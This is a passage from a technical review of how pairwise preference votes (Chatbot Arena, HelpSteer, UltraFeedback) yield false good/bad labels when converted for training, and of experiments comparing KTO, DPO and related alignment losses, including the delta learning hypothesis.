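| Expert software tasks, top 25 models, early 2026 | 13% | AI Engineer |

These rows differ in date, models, and task, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. They do suggest that a developer can't assume that the both-bad rate in a new dataset will be 17%.

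The developer also can't get the rate from a leaderboard. Leaderboard scores have an arbitrary zero, for the same reason reward scores do. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site fixes one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at a score of 1114 and places the others relative to it. Rankings also tend to treat "both are bad" votes as ties. Chen and colleagues, for instance, count both kinds of vote as half a win for each side when they rate the models. That is reasonable for ranking, but it removes the information that the conversion needs. *The Value of Personalization* keeps "both bad" as a separate outcome.

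A developer who makes training pairs from Arena votes can avoid some false labels by keeping only the votes that have a winner. Those voters could have rejected both responses but didn't, so the preferred responses should be acceptable more often than in a dataset whose annotators had to pick a winner. The dispreferred responses could still be good or bad.

### Better models and stricter users

"Both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models on the site improved greatly in between. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model drawn from the August 2024 comparisons would score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. If users had kept the same standard and asked similar questions, they should have chosen "both are bad" far less often in August 2024.

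To find out whether users had changed, Chen and colleagues looked at votes on unchanged models. These were dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and models whose published weights stay the same. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

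Harder prompts explain little of this. When Chen and colleagues controlled for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length, the estimate fell only to 1.57 points a month. Individual voters became stricter over time, and people who arrived later were stricter from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so voters' standards seem to have risen gradually.

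Voters' views on which model was better hardly changed during 2024. The stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend, while the rejection rate for the same pairs rose by about 14 points. If a developer had collected forced comparisons from these voters in January and again in August, the naive conversion would have produced much the same labels both times, even though the voters had become less willing to accept the answers. Absolute labels collected directly from the voters would be hard to compare over time, because a "good" from January would mean something different from a "good" from August.

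Labels that drift in this way can be partly corrected. Of the 18 fixed models with the most data, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections, averaging 1.40 points a month. Chen and colleagues measured the month-to-month change on other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average to 0.19 points. A developer who collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels over a long period could keep showing raters a fixed set of old responses and use the change in those responses' ratings to adjust the other labels.

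The study cannot show whether voters raised their threshold or read more closely and noticed more flaws. It identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people who share a connection. The data also contain no prompt text, so the prompts may have become harder in ways the tags miss. Under a standard assumption about how much the missing information could matter, unmeasured prompt features would need 36 times the influence of the measured ones to explain the whole trend.

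In Gostev's later figures for the top 25 models, users rejected both answers in about 17–20% of votes before reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest period. The decline doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, whose data end in August 2024, just before o1 came out. After that, the models probably improved faster than users' expectations did.

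Rejections on mathematics prompts started at 25–27% and dropped a lot, but they fell less for creative writing and for expert questions about medicine, finance and law. Gostev warns that people now ask harder questions, so these rates don't describe how models would do on a fixed set of prompts. In LMArena's own data, hard prompts made up about 37% of new prompts in mid-2025 and coding about 26%, both substantially more than before.

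### Pairs in which both responses are good

Pairs in which both responses are good matter as much as pairs in which both are bad, but they are harder to count because Arena has no "both are good" button. A user who likes both answers can call a tie, but many will still vote for a favourite, and that vote is recorded the same way as a vote for a good answer over a terrible one.

Ties don't reliably identify both-good pairs either. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predict draws better than how closely matched the two models are. Rating systems that ignored draws when updating the models' scores predicted the results of later comparisons better, by a relative 1–3%. A tie could mean that both answers to an easy question were right, that the question was a matter of taste, or that the voter didn't know which answer to trust.

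The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, describes a leaderboard where users compare two responses by choosing left preferred, right preferred, both good or both bad. The comparisons appear during ordinary conversations, so the prompts come from people who were already using a chatbot. But the ranking counts "both good" and "both bad" alike, as half a win for each model, and Scale AI has promised not to share the underlying votes with outsiders. Even a full count of "both good" votes would understate how often users like both responses, since those users can still choose the one they prefer.

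The both-bad rate allows a rough estimate instead. Assume, as in the earlier calculation of label errors, that each response is acceptable with probability $p$ and that $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The shares of both-bad and both-good pairs are then

$$\text{both bad} = (1-p)^2 + \rho\,p(1-p), \qquad \text{both good} = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The left-hand formula gives $p$ from a rejection rate and a value for $\rho$, and the right-hand formula then gives the share of pairs in which both responses are good. The table applies both formulas to the rejection rate across all Chatbot Arena votes and to Gostev's two later figures.

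| Both-bad pairs | Both-good pairs if $\rho = 0$ | Both-good pairs if $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 35% | 63% |
| 12% | 43% | 72% |
| 9% | 49% | 78% |

On these assumptions, both-good pairs are at least twice as common as both-bad pairs, and they become more common as rejections fall. If a good response always beats a bad one, then at a both-bad rate of 9%, between half and three quarters of the "bad" labels would go to responses that users would accept. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and the value of 0.5 for $\rho$ is only illustrative. But for chatbots that rarely produce two unacceptable answers, false "bad" labels are very likely a bigger problem than false "good" ones.

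Responses from similar models seem to succeed and fail together. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that two versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes and two sizes of the same model in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. These figures appear to include "both are bad" votes, because those votes and ordinary ties together make up about 36% of all votes in the data. Some of the difference could come from related models having similar overall strength, but most of it remained when Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs with similar gaps in their scores.

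This matters for training data because developers often sample both responses in a pair from one model, and those should be even more alike than responses from two versions of a model. When voters did pick a winner between two versions of one model, their votes were more lopsided than the models' scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues think this is because voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ. If two nearly identical essays are both fine but one has a slightly neater layout, voters may agree strongly on the neater one, and the conversion would label the other bad.

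Some preference pairs contain two good responses by design. In their HelpSteer2 study, Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, which has a category called Chat-Hard that they describe as comparing a good response with a great one. Its ordinary Chat category compares a good response with a bad one. A reward model trained on preferences with the plain Bradley-Terry loss ordered 97.5% of the Chat pairs correctly and 80.3% of the Chat-Hard pairs. Converting the pairs to absolute labels would give mostly correct labels for Chat, but nearly every "bad" label for Chat-Hard would be false because the worse response is still good.

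### Responses below a written standard

Paid annotators usually follow instructions about what to reject, so their verdicts depend less on personal expectations than the verdicts of Arena's visitors do. The HelpSteer2 annotators had to choose the better response in each pair unless they selected "Neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues meant this option for pairs in which both responses were so bad that choosing the better one was pointless.

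Being the better of two responses is a much lower bar than being acceptable. Suppose a user asks for a working program and both responses contain bugs, but one needs a single correction and the other needs rewriting. An annotator could easily choose a winner, even though the user would have to reject both as they stand. The number of "neither" votes would therefore underestimate how many pairs contain no acceptable response.

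Even that number is hard to recover from the released data. In HelpSteer2, fewer than 10% of samples had fewer than three useful annotations because annotators had skipped them or chosen "neither". Annotators may have rejected both responses more often than that, since up to five people judged each pair, and a pair could receive two "neither" votes and still have three useful annotations.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the larger follow-up dataset, uses a stricter filter. It again collected three to five judgements per pair, but removed the pair if even one annotator chose "neither". Suppose each annotator independently has a 20% chance of rejecting a particular pair. The filter would remove that pair 49% of the time with three annotators and 67% with five. It therefore removes many doubtful pairs that most annotators would have accepted, as well as the clearly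 bad ones.

This filtering probably makes the data better for training, but it also makes the problem look smaller than it is. None of the 40,476 released samples has a "neither" vote. Yet the original responses came from 17 models of widely varying ability, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4, and the prompts included coding and science tasks. Some of the weaker models must have produced pairs in which neither response was good. Developers who apply the naive conversion to a similar unfiltered dataset should expect more false "good" labels than the released data would suggest.

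Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer2 annotators no "both good" option, so that they would choose between the responses and look harder for differences. In 22% of the samples, the annotators disagreed so evenly that their average preference rounded to zero. For example, two might slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefer the other. The researchers didn't train reward models on these pairs. An even split suggests that the two responses were close in quality, but they might have been equally good or equally poor.

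Numerical ratings can help show how often both responses are good or both are bad, because any threshold classifies each response as one or the other. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset from 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of responses from a range of models. In about 17% of its pairs, the two responses reportedly have equal ratings. Any threshold would put both on the same side, so if one is labelled good and the other bad, one label must be wrong by GPT-4's own standard. Many pairs with unequal ratings would also fall on the same side. For instance, scores of 4 and 5 are both above a threshold of 3. The 17% is therefore a minimum for both-good and both-bad pairs combined, and doesn't show how many there are of each.

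However, AI ratings are a shaky basis for an absolute standard. Girrbach and colleagues found that the scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. According to the HelpSteer3 paper, GPT-4 orders only 86.0% of pairs correctly on RewardBench and tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. A score distribution from such a rater may reflect the rater's leniency more than how many responses people would accept.

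Safety labels provide a clearer standard. PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, two datasets from researchers at Peking University, record whether each response is safe as well as which one annotators preferred. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house and both responses give instructions, annotators can still prefer the vaguer one as less harmful, and the naive conversion would then label that response good. With the separate safety labels, a developer can see that both responses are bad, count such pairs and label them correctly.

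The same labels identify pairs in which both responses are safe. Both might refuse to help with the burglary, but one might also suggest calling a locksmith if the user is locked out. The plain refusal may lose the comparison, but labelling it bad could teach a model to avoid safe refusals. Whether it counts as bad depends on whether the developer cares only about safety or also about helpfulness. PKU-SafeRLHF collects separate preferences for the two.

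The rate of unsafe pairs in either dataset wouldn't apply to ordinary conversations, because many of the prompts are meant to provoke harmful answers and the models that wrote the responses are old. A current model would refuse many of the requests those models accepted, so safe pairs would be more common, and so would false "bad" labels on safe responses.

### Responses worse than the model's own

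About 80% of UltraFeedback's preferred responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. If someone trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this dataset and labels the preferred responses as good, most of the "good" examples will be a weaker model's work. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch.

The 80% figure is based on the overall strength of the model that wrote each response, so it isn't the share of responses that are worse than what Llama would have written. On Arena's rating scale, a model rated 100 points below another still has an expected score of about 36% against it. The preferred responses also won their comparisons, so they are probably better than what the models that wrote them produce on average. Many of them could beat Llama's answer to the same prompt. A direct estimate would require generating Llama's answers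 and having someone compare them with the preferred responses.

A figure like this rises as models improve, because the responses in a dataset stay the same. In August 2024, 80% of model appearances on Chatbot Arena were by models rated above every model on the site in May 2023. A dataset from May 2023 would contain only responses from models weaker than these. HelpSteer3's responses came from models that were popular in August 2024, and they are now well behind what a strong model would write.

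Developers can stop the rate from rising by having the model write both responses. Here a response counts as bad if it is worse than the model's median response to that prompt. If the two responses are independent samples and the judge always picks the better one, the earlier label-error calculation applies with $p = 0.5$. A quarter of the "good" labels and a quarter of the "bad" labels are then wrong, however good the model becomes.

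Pairs from a much stronger model have the opposite problem, because both answers are usually better than anything the small model being trained would have written. The conversion still labels the dispreferred answer bad, so the small model is trained to avoid it, although imitating it would have been an improvement. The same UltraFeedback pair, with the same judge's preference and converted labels, can therefore be both-good for a very weak model and both-bad for a strong one.

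## Experiments that split preference pairs into good and bad examples

Researchers can test how much false labels harm training, rather than just count them, by training one model on intact pairs and another on the same pairs split into good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran the first large set of such experiments when they introduced KTO. In most of them, KTO on split pairs did at least as well as DPO on intact ones, but later comparisons are more mixed.

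### The first large test

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7 to 30 billion. The training data combined Anthropic's HH, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and OpenAssistant. DPO models were trained on $n$ preference pairs, and KTO models on the same responses as $2n$ examples labelled good or bad. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the answers that SFT would have used as targets, many of them written by people. For each prompt, it chose the more helpful, harmless and concise answer.

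After SFT, KTO and DPO had similar win rates at every model size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly at 7B and 30B, but the difference was not significant on the Pythia models. Models trained with DPO but without SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, whereas KTO kept answers at about their original length. Some of KTO's advantage without SFT may therefore come from steadier training rather than from the labels.

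In a second experiment, they trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7B model based on Mistral, for one pass through UltraFeedback. They tested it on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), writing short programs (HumanEval), difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH) and questions in several languages (TydiQA), and on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
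|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, $z_0$ fixed at zero | 58.5 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, no reference model | 57.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |
| KTO, logarithmic curve | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

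KTO's advantage over DPO depended on the benchmark. KTO scored 13.5 points higher on GSM8K (math) and 8.5 higher on BBH (reasoning). The two were almost level on MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming), and KTO was 5.3 points behind on TydiQA (multilingual questions).

The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. In that case, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. KTO's lead over DPO is probably real, but the 3.5-point gap between KTO and its one-response version could easily be due to chance.

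### Breaking up the pairs

KTO might have benefited from seeing both responses in each pair, even as separate examples. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt, with its label. This halved the UltraFeedback data, but KTO still beat DPO on GSM8K, BBH and AlpacaEval 2, and it now also beat DPO on TydiQA.

A repeat of the test used Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, where many prompts have several responses, so keeping one per prompt removed 72% of the data. The people who wrote those responses hadn't seen one another's, which makes the remaining rows more like ordinary feedback on single answers. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the dataset's own in 60.0% of cases, compared with 65.2% for KTO trained on all the responses and 63.1% for KTO trained on one per prompt. Each figure has a 90% margin of error of nearly 4 points, so this test doesn't clearly separate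 the three.

Human judges found a clearer difference between KTO and DPO. Hired annotators compared answers in 214 OpenAssistant conversations and preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's in 72.9% of them, against 62.1% for the DPO model, a statistically significant difference. They judged the KTO model trained on all the responses, not the version trained without pairs.

In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues unbalanced the labels by removing up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B, which left most of the bad examples without their winning partners. KTO still outperformed DPO. But they also raised the weight on each remaining good example to 13.33, so the good examples together still had a third more weight than the bad ones. The test shows that KTO can learn from a small, heavily weighted set of good examples, but not that it can learn without any.

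The most surprising baseline was a simplified form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers traditionally used with reward models. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on only the responses already in the dataset, with a reward of +1 for every winner and −1 for every loser, instead of generating new responses and scoring them with a reward model. They also limited changes to each token's probability. Once it had quadrupled or fallen to a quarter of its starting value, moving it further in that direction no longer improved the loss.

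This offline PPO matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it fell well behind. The comparison isolates the value of a learned reward, because +1 and −1 carry no information about how far apart two responses are. But four of the six models on which offline PPO matched DPO had 7B parameters or fewer, and at that size no method in the comparison gained much over SFT alone, so even a poor reward could look adequate. Offline PPO was also unstable and sensitive to its settings, which is partly why Ethayarajh and colleagues later developed KTO.

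None of these runs tests whether the labels are true, because each label came from a comparison, even with one response per prompt. Testing the labels would require judging each response on its own, then comparing training on those judgements with training on the converted labels. The win rates don't show whether the labels are true either, since they record only which of two answers the judge preferred.

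### Loss function or data format?

KTO's lead might come from its loss function rather than from splitting the pairs. The last row of the UltraFeedback table helps separate these effects. It reports a version of KTO that keeps the split pairs and their labels but replaces the S-curve with the logarithm of the logistic function, which DPO also uses.

That one change removes nearly all of KTO's lead. The logarithmic version scored within 1 point of DPO on five of the six benchmarks and within 2.5 points on the other. Splitting the pairs therefore seems to have made almost no difference in this experiment, and the gains on mathematics and reasoning seem to have come from the S-curve. The table doesn't include a test of the S-curve on intact pairs, which would make the comparison more complete.

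*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) supports the same reading with a different loss, DDRO, which also treats each response separately. On paired UltraFeedback data, DDRO stayed within 2 points of DPO on four benchmarks and beat it on AlpacaEval by about 6 points with Pythia 6.9B and 4 with LLaMA 7B. Methods trained on identical single-response labels differed much more from each other. With Pythia 1.4B, KTO scored 73.6% on AlpacaEval and BCO scored 42.8%. These models are weak, with MMLU scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the results provide little evidence about mathematics or knowledge.

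The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, complicates comparisons of KTO and DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at a rate two to ten times DPO's. For models of about 8B parameters, they recommend $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for KTO, against DPO's usual $5 \times 10^{-7}$. In their own experiments they mostly used DPO's default for both methods, which should have favoured DPO if it favoured either.

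Later studies that use the same learning rate for both methods don't necessarily compare them fairly, and could put KTO at a disadvantage. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), for instance, used $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for each, a hundredth of the rate recommended for KTO. This doesn't prove that KTO was undertrained there, because the best rate depends on the model and the data.

DPO may also have had too little tuning in the original experiments. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that KTO benefits from extra adjustable settings. In the UltraFeedback ablations, changing $\beta$ or the weight on good examples, with the same labels, moved KTO's GSM8K score between 43.0 and 54.0 and its BBH score between 30.5 and 52.6. The range on GSM8K is nearly as wide as KTO's lead over DPO, and the range on BBH is more than twice as wide.

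*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) repeated the comparison, trying a range of $\beta$ values for each method. With Pythia-6.9B and Anthropic's HH data, KTO clearly beat DPO and gave responses of a more reasonable length. With a Mistral-7B model and UltraFeedback, a setup much like the original experiment's, DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and KTO scored higher on MT-Bench (5.98 against 5.52 out of 10). Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that KTO scored much higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so that lead probably depended at least partly on how they set up DPO.

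### Later comparisons with DPO

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), the most extensively tuned comparison, named DPO but not KTO among the five methods that were consistently best on summarisation and on Anthropic's HH. It tested 17 training methods in more than 3,500 runs with a 2B Gemma model, trying three values for each of three settings per method after consulting the methods' inventors. However, its version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the results can't separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of keeping pairs intact.

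Li (2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*) kept the data and software fixed and changed only the loss. The starting models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct models from 0.5B to 7B, and the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. KTO and DPO performed about equally up to 3B. At 7B, KTO raised the starting model's score from 75.8% to 80.2%, while DPO raised it to 83.9%.

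Li also trained DPO and 19 alternatives, including KTO, five times each at 1.5B. KTO averaged 50.5% and DPO 49.8%, well within the variation between runs, and none of the 19 was significantly better than DPO. On mathematics problems harder than those in the training data, all the methods tested at 1.5B scored within about half a point of one another. The 7B result is less certain because a software bug made repeated runs at that size identical, so they couldn't show the normal variation. Some of the differences at 7B also reflected whether the models wrote their answers in the expected format. Li gave every method a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is twice DPO's usual default and a fifth of KTO's.

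Whether KTO or DPO does better can depend on whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two pretrained models on answers from Reddit's AskEngineers forum and used GPT-5-nano to compare the models' answers with the ones people had preferred. With Llama-3.1-8B, KTO beat DPO without SFT but lost to it after SFT, which fits the earlier finding that KTO needs SFT less than DPO does. With OLMo-3-7B, KTO beat DPO both with and without SFT.

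KTO did better than DPO in *Bathys* (2026), which describes agents that search the web for answers to difficult questions. After SFT, KTO improved both the 9B and the 27B agent, and DPO made both worse. On the 200-question test, the KTO agent answered 15 more questions correctly than the DPO agent at 9B but only 6 more at 27B, where it answered 3 more than the SFT agent.

| Model and test | DPO | KTO | Source |
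|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, school mathematics | 49.1 | 51.2 | Li |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school mathematics | 83.9 | 80.2 | Li |
| Llama-3.1-8B, engineering questions, no SFT | 60.7 | 64.2 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, engineering questions, after SFT | 64.0 | 61.0 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| OLMo-3-7B, engineering questions, no SFT | 60.3 | 61.3 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| OLMo-3-7B, engineering questions, after SFT | 60.0 | 62.7 | Karouzos and colleagues |
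| 9B search agent, web research | 49.5 | 57.0 | *Bathys* |
| 27B search agent, web research | 63.5 | 66.5 | *Bathys* |

If false labels hurt KTO, it should do better relative to DPO when the labels are known to be right. This can be checked in programming, where software can verify each answer. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) labelled programs good if they passed their tests and bad if they failed. It used these labels for KTO training, and pairs of one passing and one failing program from the same pool for DPO training. The two methods' scores differed by at most 1.2 points on each of seven measures.

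In mathematics, *Step-KTO* (2025) also took its labels from checked answers. After one round of training, an 8B model solved 56.2% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 with KTO and 58.2%, or ten more problems, with a version of DPO that also trains directly on the winning answers.

So correct labels didn't give KTO an obvious lead over DPO in either study, possibly because they help DPO too, since every pair then contrasts a right answer with a wrong one. The tasks also differ too much from ordinary conversation for these results to show how much harm false labels do there.

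DPO has trouble when the two responses are nearly identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) trained models to call software tools, where a good call and a bad one might differ in only one number. The paper attributes DPO's failure on this data to that similarity. DPO's update depends on the difference between the two responses' gradients, the directions that would make each response more likely, and this difference can be very small when the calls are almost identical. KTO's updates for the two calls also mostly cancel at the start of training, but they cancel less once the slope of its S-curve differs between the calls. Splitting the pair may therefore help here, even though it discards information.

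### Images and diffusion language models

In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) also split preference pairs, adapting KTO to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their dataset, Pick-a-Pic v2, consists of comparisons between two images for the same prompt. They labelled an image desirable if anyone had ever preferred it, and undesirable otherwise. This gave 237,530 desirable images and 690,538 undesirable ones.

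The rule avoids giving an image both labels, but images that appear in more comparisons are more likely to be labeled good, because each comparison is another chance to win. An image that won one comparison and lost nine is labeled good, while an image that lost its only comparison, against an excellent image, is labeled bad.

Human judges preferred the resulting model's images to the original model's 75% of the time, and to those of Diffusion-DPO, which trains on intact pairs, 69% of the time. The study collected 300 judgements in all, on 100 prompts. It used the published Diffusion-DPO model instead of training a new one under matched conditions, so the 69% can't be credited to the split labels alone.

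Both DPO and KTO require the probability that a model will produce a given response, which is impractical to compute exactly for diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage in parallel. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) used an estimate of a lower bound instead. They labelled chosen responses desirable and rejected ones undesirable, and used the average score in each training batch in place of $z_0$. An AI judge preferred the trained 8B model to the original in 62.3% of cases after training on UltraFeedback and 65.9% after training on a smaller mixed dataset. These win rates show that the model can learn from split pairs, but they don't measure whether training on intact pairs would have worked better.

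### Do "bad" labels carry more information?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) uses KTO's success as evidence in a broader argument that people can specify what is wrong with a response more reliably than what makes it good. Whether one answer is better than another depends on the reader, the purpose and many qualities of the answers. A false statement or a broken formatting rule is easier to check, and each new prohibition narrows the set of allowed answers. Cheng therefore expects "undesirable" labels to be more informative than "desirable" ones, and interprets KTO's separate weights for losses and gains as reflecting this difference.

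The weights give that reading little support. The usual settings weight good and bad examples equally or favour good ones, although Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest favouring bad ones when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic answers. In their UltraFeedback tests, equal weights scored higher than all uneven weights on both GSM8K and BBH. Halving the weight on good examples reduced the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, while doubling it reduced the score to 45.3. With milder changes, lowering the weight on good examples did less damage than raising it. BBH was 50.6 when good examples had three quarters of the weight of bad ones, and 45.4 when they had a third more.

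Jindal and colleagues compared the two labels more directly by removing some good examples in one set of runs and some bad examples in another. Their model benefited more from the good examples. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues also favored good examples, sampling them 80% of the time although they made up only about a quarter of the images. But Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO with good examples alone gave results similar to SFT when $\beta$ was small, so bad examples probably contribute something that imitating good examples can't.

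Cheng's better evidence comes from Negative Sample Reinforcement, a 2025 method that penalises wrong reasoning and never rewards correct reasoning. It matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks. However, its "bad" labels went to wrong answers, whereas the naive conversion labels a response "bad" merely because it lost a comparison. Cheng criticises comparisons for compressing many qualities into one choice, and a "bad" label made from a comparison has the same defect. He also accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples.

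Even when both labels are true, which one is more informative depends on how many responses are acceptable. In information theory, a label that occurs with probability $q$ carries $-\log_2 q$ bits. If only one response in ten is acceptable, a "good" label carries 3.3 bits and a "bad" one 0.15. If nine in ten are acceptable, as might be the case for a strong model, the figures swap and Cheng's argument looks much stronger. But by the earlier calculation, most losing responses are then acceptable too, so most of the conversion's "bad" labels are wrong.

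## Experiments on pairs whose preferred response is poor

The naive conversion labels a preferred response good even when the model being trained already writes better ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs in which even the preferred response was worse than what the model could already write. The models improved slightly when trained on the preference pairs, but became clearly worse when trained to imitate the preferred responses.

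### Weak winners from UltraFeedback

Geng and colleagues started with UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100, including those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091. The two models they wanted to train were rated higher, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 1103 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 1176. For each prompt, they paired the response that GPT-4 had scored highest with a lower-scoring one. They trained each Llama model either with DPO on the pairs or with SFT on the preferred responses alone. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and following instructions.

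| Model | Before training | After SFT on the winners | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the winners is the most extreme conversion of preference data. It treats every winner as a good example and discards the losers, so the training data no longer shows that a winner was only the better of two poor answers. The 8B model's scores dropped most on instruction-following tests, from 24.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 78.2 to 59.9 on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit rules about format or length.

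DPO's gain on the 8B model was only 0.6 points, and more than half of it came from IFEval. The difference between DPO and SFT is much more convincing. SFT on the preferred responses lowered the model's score by 7.8 points, but DPO, which used the same responses together with the rejected ones, did not lower it overall.

Some of these winners may still have been better than what Llama would have written. To rule this out, another experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses to 50,000 prompts as the preferred ones and responses from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the dispreferred ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The differences are small but in the direction one would expect if the quality gap was responsible for the gain.

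Geng and colleagues call the quality gap between the two responses the "delta". Their delta learning hypothesis is that training on this gap can improve a model even when neither response is better than what the model already writes. They also cite earlier work in which training models to prefer the less wrong of two verifiably wrong answers could improve their performance on knowledge puzzles and on writing biographies.

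### Preferring three headings to two

The clearest demonstration measures quality by a deliberately trivial standard, the number of bold headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections when a prompt asked for them. Geng and colleagues built sets of 16,384 training examples from responses with a fixed number of headings, then counted the headings the model wrote after training.

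| Training | Headings in preferred response | Headings in dispreferred response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

If more headings are better, a response with three is worse than the model's usual output, and labelling it good is a mistake. Training the model to imitate such responses lowered its average to 4.4 headings. But when DPO trained it to prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, far beyond anything in the training data. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the increase came from the difference in headings within pairs, not from DPO itself.

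The resulting model put nearly every word in bold, which nobody would want. The preference for three headings over two doesn't show where the improvement stops. Someone who wanted about three headings and someone who wanted as many as possible would make the same choice. Absolute labels on responses with 3, 6 and 81 headings would distinguish these two people, but the naive conversion can't supply those labels.

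Geng and colleagues chose the training settings that performed best on validation data, which here probably meant those that produced the most headings. Gentler training might have reduced the overshoot. Imitation can overshoot too, since SFT on responses with nine headings produced responses with 24.6 headings.

### Small models as the source of preference data

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training recipe, Tülu 3, an openly published method for turning a pretrained Llama model into an assistant. Its preference data comes from a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o judges the responses, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used no judge. Instead, a small model wrote every preferred response, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every dispreferred one.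 The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | Various | 63.0 |

Training on the best of the cheap datasets worked as well as training on the expensive one. With a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, it gave a score of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data. When the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs were relabelled, GPT-4o's new labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave a similar average of 62.9.

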